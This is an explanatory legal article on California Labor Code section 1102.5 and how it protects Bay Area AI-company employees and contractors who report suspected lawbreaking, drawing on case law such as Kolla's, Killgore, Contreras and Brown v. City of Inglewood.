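# California Labor Code section 1102.5 as whistleblower protection for Bay Area AI employees

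## What is section 1102.5, and why does it matter to AI employees in the Bay Area?

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the state's general whistleblower statute. It forbids employers from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, either to the government or to someone inside the company who can do something about it. The Legislature enacted it in 1984 without AI in mind, but it matters to people who build AI systems because many of them work in California and the rest of US law gives whistleblowers at private companies little protection.

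### At-will employment

Most American workers are employed at will, the default US rule under which an employer may fire a worker at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid. Suppose an AI company fires an engineer the day after she tells her manager that a product is unsafe. She could prove that she was right about the product and that the company fired her because of the warning, and still lose in court unless a law forbids firing her for that reason.

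Some whistleblower protection comes from court decisions rather than statutes. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the usual exception to at-will employment, which bars an employer from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. The exception varies from state to state, and the institute objects that an employee, even one with a lawyer, often cannot tell beforehand whether it will apply to her. That makes it a poor basis for deciding whether to risk a career, whereas a statute at least sets out its conditions in advance.

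Legislators write such statutes to protect workers' other rights. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Employment violation complaints* (2020), called laws against retaliation the bedrock of every other workplace right, since a right to a safe worksite is worth little if an employer can fire someone for invoking it. Retaliation here means dismissal, demotion or other punishment for a report or refusal that the law protects. The staff added that if an employer gets away with firing one worker for reporting a danger, everyone still exposed to it is worse off, sometimes including the public.

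Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for the private sector. Instead, the Institute for Law & AI describes a patchwork of federal statutes tied to particular industries and subjects. Some cover railroad employees or people who process and transport food. The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers employers generally, but it protects only complaints made under that act. None of the statutes the institute lists is aimed at AI developers. When OpenAI employees objected in 2024 to the company's restrictive exit agreements, their lawyers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission and based their argument on securities law, the most readily available federal law. An AI employee whose concern fits none of these statutes has to rely on state law.

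### The statute, subdivision by subdivision

Section 1102.5 has ten subdivisions, (a) to (j), and the first three contain the main prohibitions. The California Legislature amended the section in *Protected employee conduct* (2023), which took effect in January 2024. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, a 2026 edition of the code, lists no later amendment.

Under subdivision (a), an employer may not "make, adopt, or enforce" a policy that prevents employees from disclosing suspected violations to the people and agencies listed in the section. A handbook that forbade engineers from contacting a regulator about suspected lawbreaking would therefore breach (a) even if the company never disciplined anyone under it.

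Subdivision (b) prohibits employers from retaliating against an employee for making a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets two conditions. First, the employee must make the report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who has the power to look into the problem, uncover it or fix it. Testimony or information given to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry also counts. Second, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information points to a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation.

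Subdivision (b) protects even an employee who has reported nothing, if her employer punishes her because it believes she has made a report or may make one. It also applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", which is particularly useful to AI safety staff. A company may pay someone to attack its models and write up the faults. Without this phrase, an employer might argue that such a person was just doing her job when she reported a violation, and so was not a whistleblower.

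Subdivision (c) prohibits an employer from retaliating against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would result in a violation. For example, it protects a researcher who refuses a manager's order to sign a false statement to a regulator. Unlike (a) and (b), subdivision (c) has no clause about reasonable belief. On its face, an employee who refuses must therefore meet a stricter standard than one who reports, because the activity has to be one that would break the law.

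The remaining subdivisions are shorter:

- (d) protects an employee who used these rights in a former job, so that a new employer may not hold an old report against her.
- (e) treats a government employee's report to his or her own agency as a report to the government.
- (f) makes the employer liable for a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.
- (g) exempts policies that protect lawyer-client privilege, physician-patient privilege or trade secret information, along with action against employees who breach them; trade secrets are the part most likely to come up at an AI company.
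- (h) forbids retaliation against an employee because a family member made a protected report or refusal, or because the employer thinks so.
- (i) widens "employer" to take in businesses that use workers supplied by a labor contractor, and certain employers at shared worksites.
- (j) allows a court to award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

The prohibitions bind "an employer, or any person acting on behalf of the employer", and for years it was unclear whether those words let an employee sue her manager personally. In September 2026, a California appeals court held that they do not, in *Chaudhry v. State of California*, a case that a dental assistant in a prison medical facility had brought against the state and three supervisors. According to The Legal 500's *California Court Of Appeal Holds No Personal Liability For Supervisors* (2026), the court reasoned that the text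 alone could support the employee's reading, but that neighboring sections make the employer answerable for its managers' acts and refer to damages from the employer. The National Law Review's *California Court of Appeal Finds Managers Not Liable for Whistleblower Retaliation* reports that the court did revive the retaliation claim against the state and its prison department. An AI employee can therefore sue the company under section 1102.5, but not the executive who made the decision.

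### How the statute grew

The 1984 version was much weaker. It covered only employees who took their suspicions to a government or law enforcement agency, so it did not protect those who went to their boss first, as most people probably would. In the California Supreme Court's decision in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, Justice Liu (2023) quotes a legislative analysis from 1984 that described the aim as "some minimum protection against retribution".

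The first large expansion came in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), another California Supreme Court decision, recounts that legislators wanted employees and managers who knew of illegal acts to speak up sooner and more often. The amendments protected refusals to take part in a violation, protected reports made in a previous job, and created the civil penalty, which at first applied only to corporations and limited liability companies. They also added section 1102.6, which covers what each side must prove.

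None of this helped the employee who reported internally. That change came with the 2013 amendments, in force from January 2014, and for people at technology companies it is probably the most important one in the statute's history. The California State Assembly's *SB 496* (2013), an analysis written for the floor vote, lists what the bill added:

- reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to act on them
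- retaliation based on what the employer suspects or expects an employee to report
- violations of local rules and regulations
- reports that an employee makes as part of the job

*Kolla's* shows the importance of the first item. A bartender complained to the club's owner about unpaid wages, and the owner fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The trial court rejected her section 1102.5 claim because she had complained to her employer and not to an agency. According to Liu, the Court of Appeal pointed out that the trial court had used an outdated version of the statute.

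The words "any person acting on behalf of the employer" also date from 2013. Legislators were then worried that employers and their attorneys were threatening to report workers to immigration authorities, The Legal 500 explains. The court in *Chaudhry* found nothing in that history to suggest that legislators meant to make supervisors pay damages. A smaller amendment, effective January 2016 according to Casemine's list of changes to the section, added the provisions on family members and on labor contractors' clients.

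Under the usual American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, so an employee could prove retaliation and still lose much of the award to legal fees. A 2020 California bill let courts order a losing employer to pay the employee's lawyers, but gave no matching right to employers that win. The California Chamber of Commerce and 46 other organizations objected that this would encourage litigation, and that any fee-shifting should go both ways. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that a two-way rule would deter people with good claims, who would fear having to pay the company's legal bill. They also doubted that the one-way rule would bring many weak suits, since a lawyer who hopes to collect fees from the other side has to expect to win. The reply seems right, though the committee had low-wage workers in mind. A well-paid engineer facing a large AI company's lawyers has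 some of the same problem.

Since January 2024, the penalty has gone to the employee instead of the state, and it now applies to every kind of employer. The act that made these changes also created a presumption in the employee's favor when an employer retaliates within 90 days of protected conduct. It put the presumption into sections 98.6 and 1197.5 of the Labor Code. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), the staff analysis of the bill, states that section 1102.5 already had such a presumption, but the statute's text contains none. Section 98.6 covers conduct described in the chapter that contains section 1102.5, so a whistleblower may be able to use the presumption by suing under both sections.

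The 2025 change requires the Labor Commissioner, the California official who investigates retaliation complaints and enforces the Labor Code, to write a model notice of employees' rights under the whistleblower laws. It did not amend section 1102.5 itself. Employers have had to display such a notice for years, but each could draft its own. The California Workplace Law Blog's *New Requirement for Labor Commissioner to Develop Whistleblower Posting for Employers* (2024) reports that the notice must be in type larger than 14 point and include the number of the state's whistleblower hotline. According to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *AB 2299 Whistleblower Protections Model List of Rights and Responsibilities*, an employer that posts the model notice satisfies the posting requirement. In February 2026 a legislator introduced a bill to amend section 1102.5 again, though the legislation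 tracker BillTrack50 (2026) describes the change as nonsubstantive.

### Why the Bay Area matters

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View, and Meta in Menlo Park. California employment law therefore governs a large part of the workforce that builds the most capable American models.

The Institute for Law & AI considers section 1102.5 the most important existing whistleblower law for employees at frontier AI companies, meaning those that develop the most advanced models. Its main reason is that most of these companies are based in California, and most of the employees working on the models are there too. The institute also calls the statute "quite strong" because it covers private as well as public employees, reports inside the company as well as to the government, and violations of any state, federal or local law or regulation.

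Unlike the patchwork of federal whistleblower laws, section 1102.5 does not require an AI employee to show that her concern falls under securities, workplace safety, or another field in which Congress has legislated. She also does not have to work on safety. The statute covers an accountant at an AI company who reports tax fraud on the same terms as a researcher who reports a breach of a rule on model testing.

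The institute's ranking should be read with some care. It partly reflects how weak the alternatives are, and it comes from an article arguing for new legislation, much of which covers the statute's gaps. The article also predates SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, whose own whistleblower provisions took effect in January 2026. Those provisions are specific to AI but cover a narrower set of employers and risks, so section 1102.5 is still the broadest protection most Bay Area AI employees have.

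Employees may not know that section 1102.5 protects them. The Institute for Law & AI argues that many people with valuable information stay silent by default, and that a law written expressly for AI might encourage more of them to come forward, including some whom California law already protects. A workplace poster about the existing law may also help a little, though probably not much for someone deciding whether to report her own employer.

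Section 1102.5 protects a report only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. But much of what worries AI safety staff may not break any law, such as releasing a model that the company's own tests show could help someone make a biological weapon.

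## Who is protected, and whom may they tell?

Section 1102.5 protects a person only if they are an employee and reported to someone on the statute's list. Whether the report concerned a violation of law matters only if both conditions are met. Each condition excludes some people who know a good deal about what happens inside AI companies.

### Employees and contractors

Employees of both private and public employers are "the protected class of individuals", according to the State of California's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, the official notice for California workplaces. An employee who sues must first prove that the defendant was her employer, according to the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023).

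The California Court of Appeal's *Bennett v. Rancho Cal. Water Dist.* (2019) shows how much can depend on whether a worker is an employee. Shawn Bennett staffed a water district's IT help desk under an agreement that called him an independent contractor. In 2012 he told several managers that the district had misclassified him. Within weeks the district ended the contract, and he sued under section 1102.5. By the time of the trial, two state bodies had disagreed about his status: the unemployment appeals board found that he was not an employee, and a judge in a pension dispute found that he was. The trial court treated the pension ruling as settling the matter, so the jury never considered it. The jury awarded him $794,000.

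The California Court of Appeal threw out the award and ordered a new trial. In the pension case, the district had to prove that Bennett was a contractor, and it lost because the evidence was mixed. The court held that section 1102.5 required Bennett to prove that he was an employee, so the earlier finding did not settle the question. One judge dissented, reasoning that both cases used the same standard of proof. The court also held that the common-law definition of an employee applied, which gives considerable weight to how much the hirer controls the details of the work. It rejected the district's argument that only people hired through its formal procedures could qualify.

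Then the law changed. Since January 2020, California has used what lawyers call the ABC test to separate employees from contractors. Under the California Labor Code's *Labor Code section 2775*, anyone who provides labor or services for pay is an employee unless the hirer demonstrates all of the following:

- **A:** The worker is free from the hirer's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
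- **B:** The work falls outside the usual course of the hirer's business.
- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

The test applies "for purposes of this code", meaning the Labor Code, which includes section 1102.5. According to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5*, a worker is not an independent contractor merely because a contract calls her one or because she is paid as one.

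On its face, the 2020 law reverses the burden that Bennett faced, but some doubt remains. The notes to the 2023 jury instruction still quote *Bennett* for the rule that the plaintiff must prove employment, and they do not mention the ABC test. An employer could also argue that the test does not apply where the Legislature has specifically defined employment, and that section 1106 defines "employee" for section 1102.5. That argument looks weak, because the court in *Bennett* found that section 1106 gives the word no special meaning.

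### Red-teamers, data workers and outside evaluators

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats the exclusion of contractors as a serious gap in California law, because frontier AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). It says a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. Her chances seem better than the institute suggests, given the ABC test.

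If a red-teamer on a six-month contract works beside an AI developer's own red team, the developer would have to satisfy all three parts of the test, and part B looks the hardest. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency says that a plumber who fixes a leak in a shop is working outside the shop's usual business, but cake decorators who regularly work on a bakery's custom cakes are not. It adds that contractors in roles comparable to those of existing employees will probably count as doing the company's usual work. The red-teamer resembles the cake decorators because testing models is a normal part of developing them.

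The ABC test may not apply to an established security consultant. California exempts genuine dealings between businesses if they meet a long list of conditions. Among other things, the consultant must have a written contract and a separate place of business, be free to take other clients, and be able to negotiate her own rates. If the exemption applies, the worker's status depends on an older test from the *Borello* case, which weighs many factors but gives the most weight to the hirer's control over the work. The hirer still has to prove that the worker is a contractor, but it probably can if the consultant has ten clients.

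Data workers, who label training material or rate a model's answers, are harder to classify because many work for a supplier rather than for the AI developer. They can be employees of the supplier. Section 1102.5's definition of an employer also includes certain businesses that use a labor contractor's workers, so the developer may be liable too if it retaliates.

Another exception to the ABC test covers people who sign up individually. *Labor Code section 2782* applies *Borello* instead when a "data aggregator" gathers feedback from a "research subject". The subject must control the content of her feedback, exercise independent judgment, and be able to turn down requests without penalty. Someone who tries a new chatbot and writes down her opinion of it may fit this exception. Someone who labels thousands of images according to a rulebook fits badly, partly because the section excludes people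 who take part solely to complete individual tasks, unless the tasks relate to giving such feedback. Rating chatbot answers against detailed guidelines falls between the two.

Outside evaluators who test a developer's models usually work for a separate organization. Section 1102.5 forbids that organization from punishing its own staff for reporting suspected lawbreaking, even by the client. The Judicial Council of California quotes *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco*, a 2013 appeals decision that held that the statute covers reports of unlawful acts by third parties. The court observed that an employer may have a financial motive to suppress such reports.

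But the evaluation organization is not the developer's employee, so section 1102.5 gives it no claim if the developer responds to a report by canceling the contract or cutting off access to its models. SB 53 does not cover this situation either, according to the Institute for Law & AI. An evaluator's staff may therefore have good legal protection against their own managers, who still have a strong reason to want them to keep quiet.

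### Officers and directors

In *Brown v. City of Inglewood* (2025), the most recent major ruling on who counts as an employee, the California Supreme Court held unanimously that elected officials are not employees under section 1102.5 and so cannot sue under it. Wanda Brown, the city's elected treasurer, had accused the mayor of overpaying a contractor by about $77,000. She alleged that the city then removed her from committees, restricted her access to financial records and cut her monthly salary from $8,000 to $1,404.

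The statute's wording did not settle the question, so the court turned to its history. Legislators extended section 1102.5 to public workers in 1992, after a building inspector in Pomona complained of retaliation for reporting his supervisor to the police. They were concerned with ordinary staff who have bosses, unlike elected officials, who answer to voters. Older whistleblower laws that the legislators had in mind also referred to officers or people holding office, but the 1992 provision did not. Brown pointed out that she received regular paychecks and an employee's tax forms, and argued that she would pass the common-law test. The court replied that the test does not control when a statute's history and purpose support a different reading.

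The California Supreme Court expressly left open other questions about officers and employees, including those that matter for executives and directors at AI companies. It quoted a 1990 legal dictionary definition under which "employee" in corporation law includes an officer but not a director. If courts follow that usage, a salaried chief scientist would be protected. An outside director who learned of a violation through her board work probably would not be, even if the company had put her on the board to oversee safety.

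### Suspected whistleblowers and their families

Courts did not always let employees sue when an employer punished them because it suspected they had made a report or would make one. In *Rope v. Auto-Chlor System of Washington*, a 2013 decision that the Judicial Council of California cites, the court applied the earlier version of the statute and found that an employer was not liable for acting out of fear of a future complaint.

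The change matters when a company looks for the source of a leak. Suppose a state agency obtains internal test results, and the company fires the researcher it suspects of sending them. She can bring a claim even if a colleague sent them. Her claim would be weaker if the company thought she had given the results to a newspaper, because the employer's belief has to concern a disclosure to someone on the statute's list.

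Subdivision (h) of the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) protects whistleblowers' family members. This matters particularly in the Bay Area, where, according to the Institute for Law & AI, both spouses often work in the AI industry and fear of harming a partner's career can be a strong reason to stay silent. The Institute criticizes SB 53 for leaving family members out of its whistleblower provisions.

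Subdivision (h) does not require the whistleblower and the family member to work for the same company. If a woman reports her employer to the state and a rival lab fires her husband because of it, the wording appears to cover him. He would still have to prove that the rival fired him because of her report, which could be difficult. The section does not define "family member", so unmarried partners cannot be sure that it includes them.

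### Remote staff outside California

Section 1102.5 does not specify where an employee has to live or work. The Institute for Law & AI reads California's whistleblower law as covering only employees whose employment contracts fall under California law. On that reading, an engineer who works from Seattle or London for a company headquartered in San Francisco is protected only if California law governs her contract, so she would need to check which law it names. This reading comes from a brief remark in a policy analysis, not a court ruling. A court might also consider where she does her work, so it remains uncertain whether the law protects remote staff.

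### The permitted recipients

The statute lists four kinds of recipients: government and law enforcement agencies; people with authority over the employee; colleagues with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation; and public bodies holding an inquiry. *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* (2022), a decision by the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court, interprets this list. Aaron Killgore was a program manager at SpecPro, a consulting firm that prepared environmental reports for government agencies. In 2017, his team was assessing the likely effects of US Army Reserve helicopter exercises at a site near Conroe, Texas, when they learned that the Army Reserve had already been flying training missions there for more than a decade. The Army Reserve's project leader, Laura Caballero, told them to leave that out of the report and to keep no written record of the issue.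 She also wanted the report in three months, though such assessments often took nine to eighteen months.

Killgore testified that he told Caballero the omission would violate federal environmental law, and that he raised its legality with his supervisor at SpecPro, William Emerson. Emerson told him to do what the client asked. In June, Caballero complained about Killgore at a meeting with SpecPro's managers, and Emerson fired him that afternoon.

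The trial court ruled for SpecPro without a trial, reasoning that telling Emerson was not protected because a manager at a private consulting firm had no power to correct a violation by the Army Reserve. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Under California's rules for reading statutes, a qualifying phrase normally applies only to the words just before it. The phrase about authority to investigate, discover or correct therefore describes "another employee", not the "person with authority over the employee". A supervisor is a permitted recipient even without the power to correct the violation.

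### Reports that are part of the job

The trial court had also discounted Killgore's report to Caballero, partly because raising such problems was one of his normal duties. The Ninth Circuit said that since 2014 the statute has protected reports made as part of an employee's duties. Killgore's position resembled an outside evaluator's, since he worked for a firm that assessed a client's plans, and he lost his job after the client objected to his findings.

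The ruling revived Killgore's claim about the reports and left the disputed facts for a jury. He lost his separate claim under subdivision (c), which protects refusals, because he had objected to the assessment but never refused to work on it. A safety researcher who protests an unlawful instruction and then carries it out would have the same problem with a refusal claim, though her protest could still be a protected report.

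In that case, a federal court was also predicting how the California Supreme Court would rule. The California Supreme Court has since agreed with part of the prediction.

### Reports of what the recipient already knows

Killgore had told Caballero about an omission that Caballero had ordered. California's appeals courts had disagreed about whether telling someone what they already know can be a "disclosure." The state's Supreme Court settled the question in *Kolla's*, the case of the bartender whom a club's owner fired for complaining that he had not paid her for three shifts. The Court of Appeal had accepted that the statute now covered internal complaints, but had still ruled against her. It reasoned that disclosing something means revealing something new, and the owner already knew that he had not paid her.

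Liu, writing for a unanimous court, held that a report can be protected even if the person who receives it already knows about the violation. "Disclose" can also mean to make something openly known, and other California laws use the word that way. Home sellers, for instance, must disclose whether the house has an oven or a patio, which buyers can often see for themselves. Section 1102.5 protects reports to colleagues who can investigate, discover or correct a violation, and someone can correct a problem she already knows about. Legislators had also used "disclose", "report" and "complain" interchangeably for decades.

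The nightclub took no part in the case, so the court appointed a lawyer to defend the lower ruling. The lawyer warned that this reading would turn everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. Liu replied that the employee must still have reasonable cause to believe there is a legal violation, which rules out mere disagreements over policy or discretionary decisions. This answer seems adequate for unpaid wages, but it may be harder to tell a disagreement from a report at an AI company, where people constantly argue about how much testing is enough.

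*Kolla's* also protects employees who report a violation that someone else has already reported. The lower court's approach would have denied protection to a worker who backed up a colleague's report, if she knew the colleague had already made it. Liu thought this would deprive employers and agencies of useful corroboration, and that people are more willing to come forward when they are not alone. So if five engineers tell the same executive that the company has skipped a legally required safety report, the fifth has the same protection as the first.

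### Whom AI employees might tell

A report to a manager is the easiest case. She must have authority over the employee, but she does not need any power over the problem, and she may already know about it or have caused it. The Ninth Circuit found that Caballero was not Killgore's supervisor because she could not hire him, fire him or direct his conditions of employment. A report to a technical lead who assigns tasks on one project may be unprotected for the same reason, unless he has authority to investigate or correct the violation.

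Whether a report to an in-house safety team is protected depends on what the company allows the team to do. If its members can open an investigation or hold up a release, they probably qualify as recipients. If they only do research, an engineer who tells one of them has told a peer, and peers are not on the statute's list of recipients. The Ninth Circuit mentioned human resources staff, ombudspersons and people who run complaint hotlines as employees who may have the necessary authority without supervising anyone. In-house lawyers and compliance officers seem to qualify too, since they normally look into suspected violations. Reporting only to an outside law firm is less safe, because its lawyers are not employees of the company.

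The statute does not mention boards of directors. A board that can dismiss the chief executive has authority over everyone below, so a report to the full board should count. A private message to a single outside director is less certain to count, because she may have no power to act alone. Sending the same message to a manager would largely remove the doubt.

Outside the company, an employee can clearly report to the state Attorney General, whose office enforces the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the office also runs the state's whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the responsible authority. A federal body that tests AI models should also count, even if it cannot punish anyone, because the statute requires only a "government or law enforcement agency". In *Killgore*, the Army Reserve qualified although it was SpecPro's customer, not its regulator. By the same reasoning,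 an engineer could report to a government department that buys her company's models.

The provision on public bodies covers testimony at a legislative hearing, but it is less certain to cover an informal chat with a legislator's aide outside any hearing or inquiry.

It is unclear whether the statute protects reports to foreign regulators. It does not limit "government" to American governments, and Liu noted that courts read the Labor Code liberally in favor of employees. But the reported violation must be of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, which suggests that legislators had American agencies in mind. An employee who wants to alert a European or British regulator would have a stronger claim to protection if she also told a California or federal agency.

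Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee's disclosure of a crime to journalists or the public, however serious the crime. If she has already reported it to the Attorney General, that report stays protected even if she later posts the evidence online. But the company can argue that it fired her for the post, particularly if the post broke a confidentiality agreement.

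## What must the employee believe, and about which laws?

An employee who reports to the right person must also have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information points to a violation of law. Courts read this to mean that she must actually believe someone has broken the law, and that her belief must be reasonable given the facts she knew when she reported. Liu described the standard in *Kolla's* as one of "objective reasonableness".

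The employee does not have to be right. Suppose an engineer finds a log that gives her reason to think her company sent false figures to a regulator, and she reports it. The statute protects her even if she was mistaken because the company had already filed a correction that she had no way of seeing. A report from an employee who thinks a practice is dangerous but legal does not meet the standard, even if a lawyer later finds a law that the practice broke.

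A jury normally decides whether a belief was reasonable. In *Veto v. the Boeing Company* (2026), the Ninth Circuit repeated that a judge may decide the question without a trial only if "there is no room for a reasonable difference of opinion". It still upheld a judgment that Boeing had won without a trial, so the rule does not guarantee an employee a jury trial.

### Honest mistakes about the law

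In *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce, Inc.*, decided in December 2025, the California Court of Appeal considered how badly an employee can misunderstand the law and still be protected. Manuel Contreras, who had a tenth-grade education according to the National Law Review, worked for the company from 2016 to 2020, mostly driving forklifts. He learned that it paid him less than coworkers who did similar work, including some with less seniority.

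*Good Faith Mistake in the Law Still Supports Employee's Retaliation Claim* (Roberts, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Contreras complained to supervisors several times without result, then contacted his local Labor Commissioner's office in August 2020. A deputy labor commissioner told him that Green Thumb might be violating California's Equal Pay Act and referred him to the office's website. Contreras printed an FAQ about the act and, after reading it, concluded that the law required equal pay for similar work.

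Contreras was wrong, because the act prohibits pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and he did not think any of these explained his wages.

Contreras took the printout to work on September 3. The human resources manager asked why he had contacted the Labor Commissioner, told him not to show the document to coworkers, and refused him a raise. Contreras replied that he would no longer drive a forklift. He later said he meant only the extra shifts he was covering for an absent colleague. The company sent him home and fired him the next day. Its letter gave several reasons, including that he had disrupted work by showing people paperwork.

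A jury found for Contreras on all three of his claims. The law firm Manatt's article *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* puts the award at $172,428, while the National Law Review puts it at more than $182,000. The trial judge then threw out the verdict on the section 1102.5 claim because Contreras had misread the Equal Pay Act.

The Court of Appeal reinstated the jury's verdict. According to the opinion's introduction, which the California Lawyers Association reproduces, the evidence allowed the jury to find that Contreras had reasonable cause to believe Green Thumb was violating the act, even though he had misinterpreted it. CDF Labor Law's *Mistaken Legal Theory Still Triggers Whistleblower Protection* (2025) quotes a passage that goes further, saying that an employee can be mistaken about the law, the facts, or both.

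Green Thumb had warned that such a rule would protect any employee with any theory, however outlandish. The court answered that the belief must still be reasonable, and found good grounds for this one. The deputy worked for the agency that enforces the act. As Plaintiff Magazine's *Prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers* (2026) recounts, more than half of the questions in the printout omitted sex, race and ethnicity. One stated that an employee could file a claim if a person with a different job title earned more for substantially similar work. The judges said they could read the whole document correctly, but a person without legal training could easily misread it. They also thought many workers would be too afraid of misunderstanding the law to report anything if they could lose their protection over a mistake.

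The court distinguished Contreras from an employee who relies on a law that does not exist. The distinction is narrow, since no law required what Contreras thought the Equal Pay Act required. But the Act is a real statute, and an official and a government document had led Contreras to misread it. An employee who merely assumes that some law must prohibit her company's conduct has no such basis for her belief.

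The decision should help engineers and researchers, most of whom have no legal training either. It probably helps an AI company's lawyers and compliance staff less, because the court asked what was reasonable for a layperson. It also shows the value of asking an agency before making a report, though Ogletree, a law firm that advises employers, suggests agencies may respond to the ruling with vaguer guidance.

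### Whether the report must name a law

*Ross v. County of Riverside*, a 2019 Court of Appeal decision, established that employees do not have to mention a law when they report a problem at work. Contreras had a printout about the Equal Pay Act in his hand, but many people who report a problem do not mention any law.

Christopher Ross was a deputy district attorney who prosecuted homicides. According to Midpage's summary of *Ross v. Cnty. of Riverside*, he found evidence that pointed away from the man his office had charged with murder, including DNA results and another suspect's recorded admissions. He repeatedly told his supervisors that they could not prove the charge beyond a reasonable doubt and recommended dropping it, which the office eventually did. Ross had also developed neurological symptoms and asked for a lighter workload while doctors tested him. He later sued the county.

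Ross never told his supervisors that he thought they were violating a particular statute. Beverly Hills Employment Law's *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019) reports that the court held section 1102.5 does not require this. It was enough that he disclosed information he reasonably believed showed a violation of the state and federal law governing prosecutors.

An employee therefore does not need to write her report like a legal complaint. But once she sues, she has to identify the particular statute, rule or regulation that she believed someone had broken. The court in *Contreras* stressed that Contreras had "pointed to some legal foundation for his suspicion" rather than relying on an unnamed statute.

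Leaving that step until the lawsuit is risky because the employee has to persuade a jury that she thought the conduct was unlawful when she reported it. A law her attorney found a year later does not prove that. A prosecutor who says that a murder charge lacks evidence is plainly talking about legal duties, but an engineer who says that a system is unreliable might not be. It would therefore help the engineer if she had written down at the time that she thought the problem was a legal one.

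### Conduct that broke no law

James Carter, a teacher and basketball coach at a California high school, lost his case because he had reported something lawful. In the spring of 2000, a student athlete told Carter that the football coach had recommended drinks containing creatine, a legal supplement, to help the student gain weight. The student bought and drank a shake containing creatine. About a week later he developed kidney problems and went to the hospital. Carter told the school's athletic director, who said he would do nothing unless the parents got involved.

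Carter took a probationary job in another district and then learned that the football coach's wife would be the interim principal at his new school. The district ended his employment after two years. A jury found that his report was a motivating reason for that decision and awarded him $1,185,258.

The Court of Appeal reversed. Irion (2007), in *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District*, wrote for the court that the decision to drop Carter might have been "arbitrary, misguided and petty", but that it was not illegal. Carter had mainly sued under the public policy exception to at-will employment, but the court considered section 1102.5 too and gave three reasons why it did not protect him:

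- Recommending a protein shake did not violate any statute, rule or regulation.
- Carter had not gone to the athletic director because he thought anyone had broken the law. He testified that he went because he knew that the student had been hurt.
- Even if he had thought so, nothing in the evidence made the belief reasonable, since creatine was legal under both state and federal law.

The first of these reasons is no longer enough on its own, because *Contreras* does not require an actual violation. The other two still hold. Carter's lawyers eventually found a school regulation that defined "medication" to include nutritional supplements. If Carter had read it before speaking up, and a state official had told him that the coach might be violating it, his case would have been more like that of Contreras. But he went to the athletic director because a student was ill, and the statute did not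 protect him.

Irion compared the case to *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District*, a 2005 decision about three reports a school employee made to a supervisor. The employee reported that a male teacher was peering into the girls' locker room, reported that a male teacher had made an off-color remark to a student, and asked for more security staff after an assault. The *Patten* court regarded these as internal personnel matters. It warned that if such reports counted, ordinary workplace communication would produce "a legion of undeserving protected 'whistleblowers'".

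Employers can still use that passage, but it has two weaknesses. Proskauer's *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School Dist* (2006) describes four alleged violations, not three, and reports that the court reversed the school district's pretrial win, so Patten's lawsuit survived. The decision also predates the 2013 amendments, so employers can no longer object that a report was made only internally, only that it did not concern a violation of law. On that test, the report about the locker room seems much stronger today than the request for more guards.

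### Disagreements over policy

An employer may also argue that an employee was only objecting to a management decision. The usual authority is *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District*, a 2012 Court of Appeal decision in a college administrator's lawsuit against her employer. She had raised concerns about several of the college's practices, and the trial judge told the jury that debatable differences of opinion about policy were not protected disclosures.

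The Court of Appeal accepted that limit but found that the judge had drawn it too broadly. Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee's report that a policy is unwise or wasteful, because that is an opinion about how to run the institution. It does protect her report if she reasonably believes that the policy violates a statute or regulation, even if she also calls the policy foolish.

This part of the decision matters for anyone who has spent months arguing with management. If an AI researcher repeatedly tells her manager that a release schedule is reckless, and later reports that the company missed a legally required filing to meet that schedule, her earlier complaints do not turn the report into a policy dispute. They may make her motives look mixed, but the statute does not require her motives to be pure.

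### Which laws count

Section 1102.5 covers violations of state and federal statutes, and of local, state and federal rules and regulations. *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a practitioner's guide, describes the statute as protecting reports about "virtually any law". That is a fair description of American legislation and regulation, but the text omits several other sources of obligation:

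- **Foreign law.** A breach of the European Union's AI Act is not a violation of a state or federal statute.
- **Voluntary commitments.** A company may promise a government or the public that it will test its models before release. Breaking the promise is not in itself a violation of a statute or regulation.
- **Company policies.** Irion quoted a California Supreme Court ruling that wrongful discharge suits are not a means of enforcing an employer's internal policies. Carter therefore gained nothing from a superintendent's testimony that he would not want teachers to provide weight-gain supplements.
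- **Industry standards.** Carter also relied on an official of the private body that oversees school sports in California, who said that he would not condone recommending a supplement. The court gave that no weight either.
- **Duties that judges have developed.** Carelessness that injures someone may make a company liable for negligence, but a duty that exists only in court decisions is not a statute, rule or regulation.

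Even an official government document may not count. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), an employee relied partly on the county's written guidelines for rebuilding homes after a fire. The California Court of Appeal held that these were guidelines, not rules, and that the statute did not protect his refusal to "violate" them. On that reasoning, a federal agency's voluntary guidance on AI risk would not count.

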